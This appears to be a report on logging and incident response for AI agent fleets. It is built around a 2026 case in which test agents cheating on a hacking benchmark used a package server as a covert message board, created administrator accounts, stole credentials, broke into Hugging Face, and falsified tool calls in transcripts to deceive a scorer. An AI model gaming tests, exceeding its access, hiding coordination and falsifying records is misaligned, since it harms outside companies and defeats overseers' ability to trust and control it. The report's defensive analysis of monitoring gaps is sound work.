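These are targets, and actual response times can be much longer. On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 of the company's secrets. Responders began shutting down the agents' access early on 20 July, at least 12 hours after the alert. A warning on 27 June had reached people in time, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Faster delivery of events would not have helped in either case.

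OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

Hugging Face says a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also used language models for the investigation afterwards, analysing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it says would usually take days. These figures don't cover how many alerts its staff receive or how many are false, and few such numbers have been published for agent fleets.

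### What the log needs for a stop order

Once someone decides to stop an agent, they have to identify everything that must stop. The answer depends on what went wrong.

| What has to stop | Fields that identify it |
|---|---|
| One run and the sub-agents it started | `session_id` and `parent_session_id` |
| A job that would start again tomorrow | `job_id` |
| Every copy of a faulty agent | The agent's `id` and `version` |
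| Every agent built on a faulty model | `model` |
| Everything that uses a compromised key | `credential_id` |
| A program still running on a particular machine | An identifier for the machine or workload |

The example record of the voided invoice has no field for the last row, so responders could find out which session caused the damage but not where to send the order to stop it. The client should log the machine or cloud workload when a session starts. The company also needs a current list of running sessions, because an agent that is reasoning or waiting may not have produced an event for several minutes.

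OpenAI is building tools that can halt tests by workload, agent type or task. During its own clean-up, staff had reported by 23 July that every workload using the affected family of models was shut down. They later found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. A search for one model name would miss other versions in the family, so the company needs a list of which versions belong together.

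A gateway can carry out a stop order by refusing all further calls from the listed sessions. But the client usually supplies the session identifier without any verification, so a faulty or malicious client could get around the block by sending a new one. The gateway should therefore also be able to block authenticated values, such as the client's registered identity or the credential. Blocking a credential stops more than necessary if agents share it. At the company with the voided invoices, all the agents use one billing key, so revoking it would halt every billing task. Separate keys would let the company block some agents without stopping the rest.

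If an agent has obtained the key that signs access tokens, responders have to replace that key as well as revoke the agent's existing credentials. Agents in the July incident had obtained this key for the package server and could create new administrator tokens whenever they needed them.

Finally, they should check that the stop order worked. Events from before the stop may still arrive late, but if an action is timestamped after the stop by more than clock differences can explain, something is still running.

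## What did the 2026 agent incidents show about logging?

The best-documented agent incident of 2026 is the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a particular weakness. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages. Hundreds of them eventually worked together to break into Hugging Face in search of information about the test.

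OpenAI had detailed transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, in which agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Yet OpenAI didn't realise that its agents had probably attacked another company until 20 July, almost ten weeks after the first message on 12 May.

### Five signals in eight weeks

OpenAI's account of the incident includes five signals that could have led the company to the problem. For each signal, the last column of the table lists a suggested search of a fleet-wide log that would have connected it to the others.

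| Date | Signal | Search that would have connected it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Every agent, in any training or test run, that had written to the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network | New administrator accounts on the package server |
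| 4 July | The package server stopped working under heavy use by agents | Requests to the server per session and per day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by unidentified AI agents | Agents' requests to Hugging Face since the spring |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual use of the package server's cloud identities | Earlier investigations that involved the same server |

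Four of the five signals involved the package server, so grouping events by server would have been the most useful view.

An agent first wrote a file to the server on 20 April, five weeks before the internal team noticed anything in late May. The agents were supposed to use the server only to download packages. If the server's log distinguished writes from downloads, a weekly search for new kinds of action could have found that file. One file wouldn't have worried anyone, but a growing number of agents writing to the same place might have.

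On 27 June, the responders connected the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board. They had the right records but decided to let the run continue. A list of new accounts might have changed their minds, because agents had created two accounts with administrator rights the evening before, at 20:28 and 20:37 UTC. OpenAI did not discover that agents had administrator access until after the outage, more than a week later.

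On **4 July**, after the outage, OpenAI took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and started a rebuilt version. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. But an internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had seen it in June. A company can make such knowledge easier to find by logging every investigation as its own event, with the servers and sessions involved and the conclusion. A search for the package server on 5 July would then have returned the earlier findings.

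The rebuild kept agents off the internet for less than 47 hours. OpenAI adds that the agents that set up the next message board came from a model trained while the old one was in use. With the trail of development decisions that Ojewale and colleagues propose, responders could look up which models were trained during the affected weeks and watch those more closely.

On 16 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. A search for its agents' contacts with Hugging Face would have found many. As early as 26 May, agents had used other people's leaked access tokens to create a repository there, though OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in. The search would have had to include the package server's log and the transcripts, because agents often reached Hugging Face through other services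 and a log of direct connections would have missed much of the activity.

Nothing in the 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert arrived. The next day they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. A company should keep such credentials where its agents' machines can't reach them, or an agent that breaks out may be able to interfere with the system that records it.

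These searches are easy to suggest in hindsight. In June, an analyst would have seen their results among many others. The 27 June decision also shows that people can have the relevant facts and still misjudge them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### A credential shared by many workloads

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the package server, so that any agent could obtain packages. As with the shared billing key, the credential alone couldn't show whether a thousand messages came from one agent or a thousand.

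The credential also made use of the message board look like permitted activity. Agents could post with the rights OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw, so a detection rule for failed logins or stolen credentials would not have triggered.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. This closed one route to administrator rights but didn't make agents easier to identify, because they could use parts of the rebuilt server without logging in, and anonymous requests contain even less information about the caller than requests made with a shared credential. Identifying the agent would have required a separate credential for each session.

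Without such credentials, outside investigators had to infer each message's author from the text. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that created each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and only the likely author for six, and left one unexplained.

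From this they conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The sample alone doesn't quite support that, since one miss in 100 is statistically compatible with a true figure just under 95%. The result is still impressive, but AI models had to search at length to establish what a simple lookup would have shown if each session had had its own credential.

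The agents had trouble identifying each other too. They chose their own names on the board, and some impersonated others. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had signed a message.

### How matching credentials connected two investigations

By 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were each investigating a break-in, and neither knew that the other's case was the same. They found out as follows:

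1. OpenAI's responders traced a file to an account with an outside storage service, where agents had been keeping data and tools.
2. Among the files they preserved from that account, they found credentials for Hugging Face.
3. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response to the break-in.
4. Hugging Face reported that the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's package server, had appeared in its investigation.

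A long random credential links two sets of records well because two companies are extremely unlikely to come across the same one by chance. The match is weaker evidence if the credential was already public. For example, agents had found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, where anybody else could have found them too. OpenAI therefore says the matching credentials made it possible that the two cases were the same. The storage account and the server's name made this much more certain.

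The comparison was possible because both companies could still recognise the stolen values. If their logs had replaced every secret with `[REDACTED]`, they would have needed the files or a list of retired keys. Plain hashes of the tokens would also have been enough.

Sharing network addresses sooner might have saved time. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it, but its investigation found the name of a server that belonged to OpenAI. A company that finds such a name can ask the server's owner to search its own log, even if the owner may also be a victim.

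### Hugging Face's record of 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its main figures. The company recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

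| Date | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

About 44% of the actions fell on 11 July, the day agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

These actions come from logs that the agents left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The figure covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, which it then matched against other records of the attack. Hugging Face was lucky to have these logs, because a more careful attacker might have left none. An ordinary company shouldn't expect an intruder to leave this much evidence, so it needs good logs of its own.

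Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. A log of only successful actions would therefore have left out most of the attack, including the failures that showed agents what to try next.

The arguments of the calls also mattered. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that every destructive request the agent sent to a cloud service included the setting `DryRun=True`, which makes the service simulate an action without performing it. A log without arguments would have listed the destructive requests without showing that they were simulations, so an investigator relying on it could have badly misjudged what the agent was trying to do.

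Hugging Face used language models to analyse the recovered actions. The first ones it tried were commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and this also kept any stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI, which gave them a version of its model without the filters. A company that plans to use a model in an investigation should therefore test it beforehand on a realistic sample of attack records.

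### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied free model use worth about $400,000 for the analysis, or roughly $300 per transcript.

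The number of board entries greatly overstates the number of messages. About 87% of the entries were pieces of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators counted just over 70,000 messages and files. An analyst who compared raw entry counts would have concluded that an agent that shared one large file was far busier than one that gave hundreds of short orders.

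The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also greatly affected what the investigators could learn. On the first visit, they received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. For the third visit, it searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location, and supplied 1,196. With these, the investigators could follow large joint projects from start to finish, and discovered that some transcripts contained falsified entries.

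Investigators should start with everyone who used the affected resource, then look for suspicious behaviour. A search for known signs of an attack finds the sessions that match what people already suspect, and can easily miss an agent that gave orders to other agents but never touched the target.

The transcripts also suggest that most of the agents studied were mainly interested in how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions alone that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these classifications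 in detail, and the two motives overlap, but nobody could have drawn this distinction from a list of commands.

The agents' reasoning was also the only place where they were likely to give a warning. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that actually alerted one. OpenAI had the evidence, but could act on it only if a person or a program read it.

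### Actions without timestamps

The transcripts had approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't recover them with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in the output of a command:

```text
t = t1 + (k / n) × (t2 − t1)
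```

Here *t1* and *t2* are two known times, *n* is the number of steps in the transcript between them, and *k* is the number of steps from *t1* to the action. Suppose an agent saw that it was 10:00, and 40 steps later saw that it was 10:20. The formula puts the tenth step at 10:05. If the agent spent most of those 20 minutes on a single step, the estimate could be off by several minutes.

To test the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test over-represents parts of a transcript where known times are close together, so errors may be larger near the beginning or end, or in long stretches without a known time.

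Such estimates are good enough for a chart of activity per hour but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first. For instance, a few agents appeared to have discovered a technique before the agent that made it popular, but the investigators couldn't rule out errors in the estimated times. A timestamp on each action would have taken a few bytes and saved the investigators from developing and testing the estimation method.

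### Missing records

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early. Others had gaps because OpenAI's system had reset the agent's working environment to an earlier state, and the transcript had lost what happened after that point. The investigators estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

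The reset problem could affect other companies. If an agent voids an invoice and the agent's environment is then reset to an earlier state, the invoice stays void, but the agent's transcript may no longer mention it. The audit log should therefore be kept separate from that environment and should record the reset as an event.

Agents also communicated in places the copy of the board didn't include. OpenAI estimates that the copy contains at least 95% of their unauthorised messages on the package server, and agents exchanged some files on outside services. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the server's rebuild on 6 July, so their account of the first message board relies mostly on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI's own list of events goes back to April.

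### Errors by the models that read the logs

Nobody could have read all these transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples but often had to rely on the agents' conclusions. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

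The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive, so a reviewer who read only the summary would have been misled.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators attribute about 5% of the agents involved to it and about 95% to an unreleased research model. They found no case in which it lied during the analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed one. A company in a similar position should use a model from another developer, at least for a second reading of the most important sessions. Different models may still make the same mistakes, so a person should check the original records before anyone acts on a serious finding.

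### Did agents falsify the logs?

Many agents wanted to change their transcripts because they believed an automatic scorer would read them and disqualify cheats. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its graders' and monitors' logs were unaffected. Both published their findings on 26 August, and Wijk's team hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand.

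| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders and monitors see |
| Records examined | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from agents that used the message board between 7 and 13 July | Reasoning, actions and results from past training and test runs, in reviews that covered millions of runs |
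| Main method | GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript, and the investigators checked examples | Retrospective reviews with its own research tools |
| Main limitation | The search missed some known cases and might miss subtle ones | OpenAI investigated its own systems and doesn't say how many attempts it observed |

The two findings could both be correct if "affected" means that an agent changed a log after OpenAI had stored it. The investigators found no successful change of that kind. Agents edited log files inside their own environments, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. In the 96 cases, a command or its output was already false when the system recorded it, and the system stored it unchanged.

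If OpenAI means that its graders and monitors received only true information, its claim conflicts with the investigators' finding of false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record that shows what actually ran, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in its report. Until it does, the investigators' finding is the better guide to whether a transcript can be trusted, because they describe specific cases and how they looked for them.

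OpenAI's statement about graders is also less reassuring than it sounds. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI never used the scorer agents were trying to deceive, so the incident doesn't show whether a falsified transcript would have misled a scorer.

The 7% shouldn't be applied to OpenAI's agents in general, because the transcripts came mainly from the small share of its tens of thousands of agents that found the board, where agents exchanged ideas about cheating. All the falsified calls that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler cases and found none, and they argue that serious falsification would probably have left some intermediate cases. Their argument is reasonable, but successful falsification is by nature hard to find.

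A second record from outside the agent's environment might have exposed the 96 cases, which tamper-evident storage would not have prevented. Preparing a false entry also left traces earlier in the same transcript, so a monitor that read the whole session was more likely to detect the false entry than one that read only the false call.

### Would OpenAI's current monitoring have raised the alarm earlier?

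The dates are consistent with OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the break-in. Agents reached the internet from the rebuilt package server on 8 July at 00:06 UTC and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production system more than three days later, on 11 July at 04:38.

One reason the alarm didn't come earlier is that OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in its staff's coding work and less in research. It has since extended the monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. This change is sensible whether or not the claim about timing is right.

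The claim is untested. OpenAI gives no trial results, and the METR and Redwood investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned improvements. A fair test would run the monitor on all that week's sessions, without marking which ones mattered, and report how many harmless sessions it flagged. Given the decision of 27 June, the test would also have to cover what people did with the alert.

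### How long incidents stayed hidden

Other agent incidents in 2026 also became known only weeks or months after they happened. An agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, on 18 June, but this was not known until August. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had committed breaches as far back as April.

| Event | Date | Came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
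| First data from Hugging Face's production system | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July | 2 days |
| The same event | 11 July | OpenAI recognised its agents' probable role on 20 July | 9 days |
| First message between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | An internal team saw the board in about late May | 2 weeks |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | At least 6 weeks |
| Earliest of the breaches by Anthropic's models | April | Anthropic's disclosure in July | 2 to 4 months |

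The last row overstates the time to discovery if Anthropic found the breaches before announcing them. The company under attack made the fastest discovery. OpenAI took a week longer to recognise the same break-in, although it had the agents' transcripts.

These delays are a reason to keep the full text of agent sessions longer than the 60 days suggested earlier. With a 60-day limit, the text of the first message on OpenAI's server would have expired on 11 July, nine days before the company understood what its agents had done. The text from the Medicare portal access would have expired on 17 August, and everything from April would have been gone before July. Keeping the text for six months for agents that can reach systems outside the company would have covered all of these cases.
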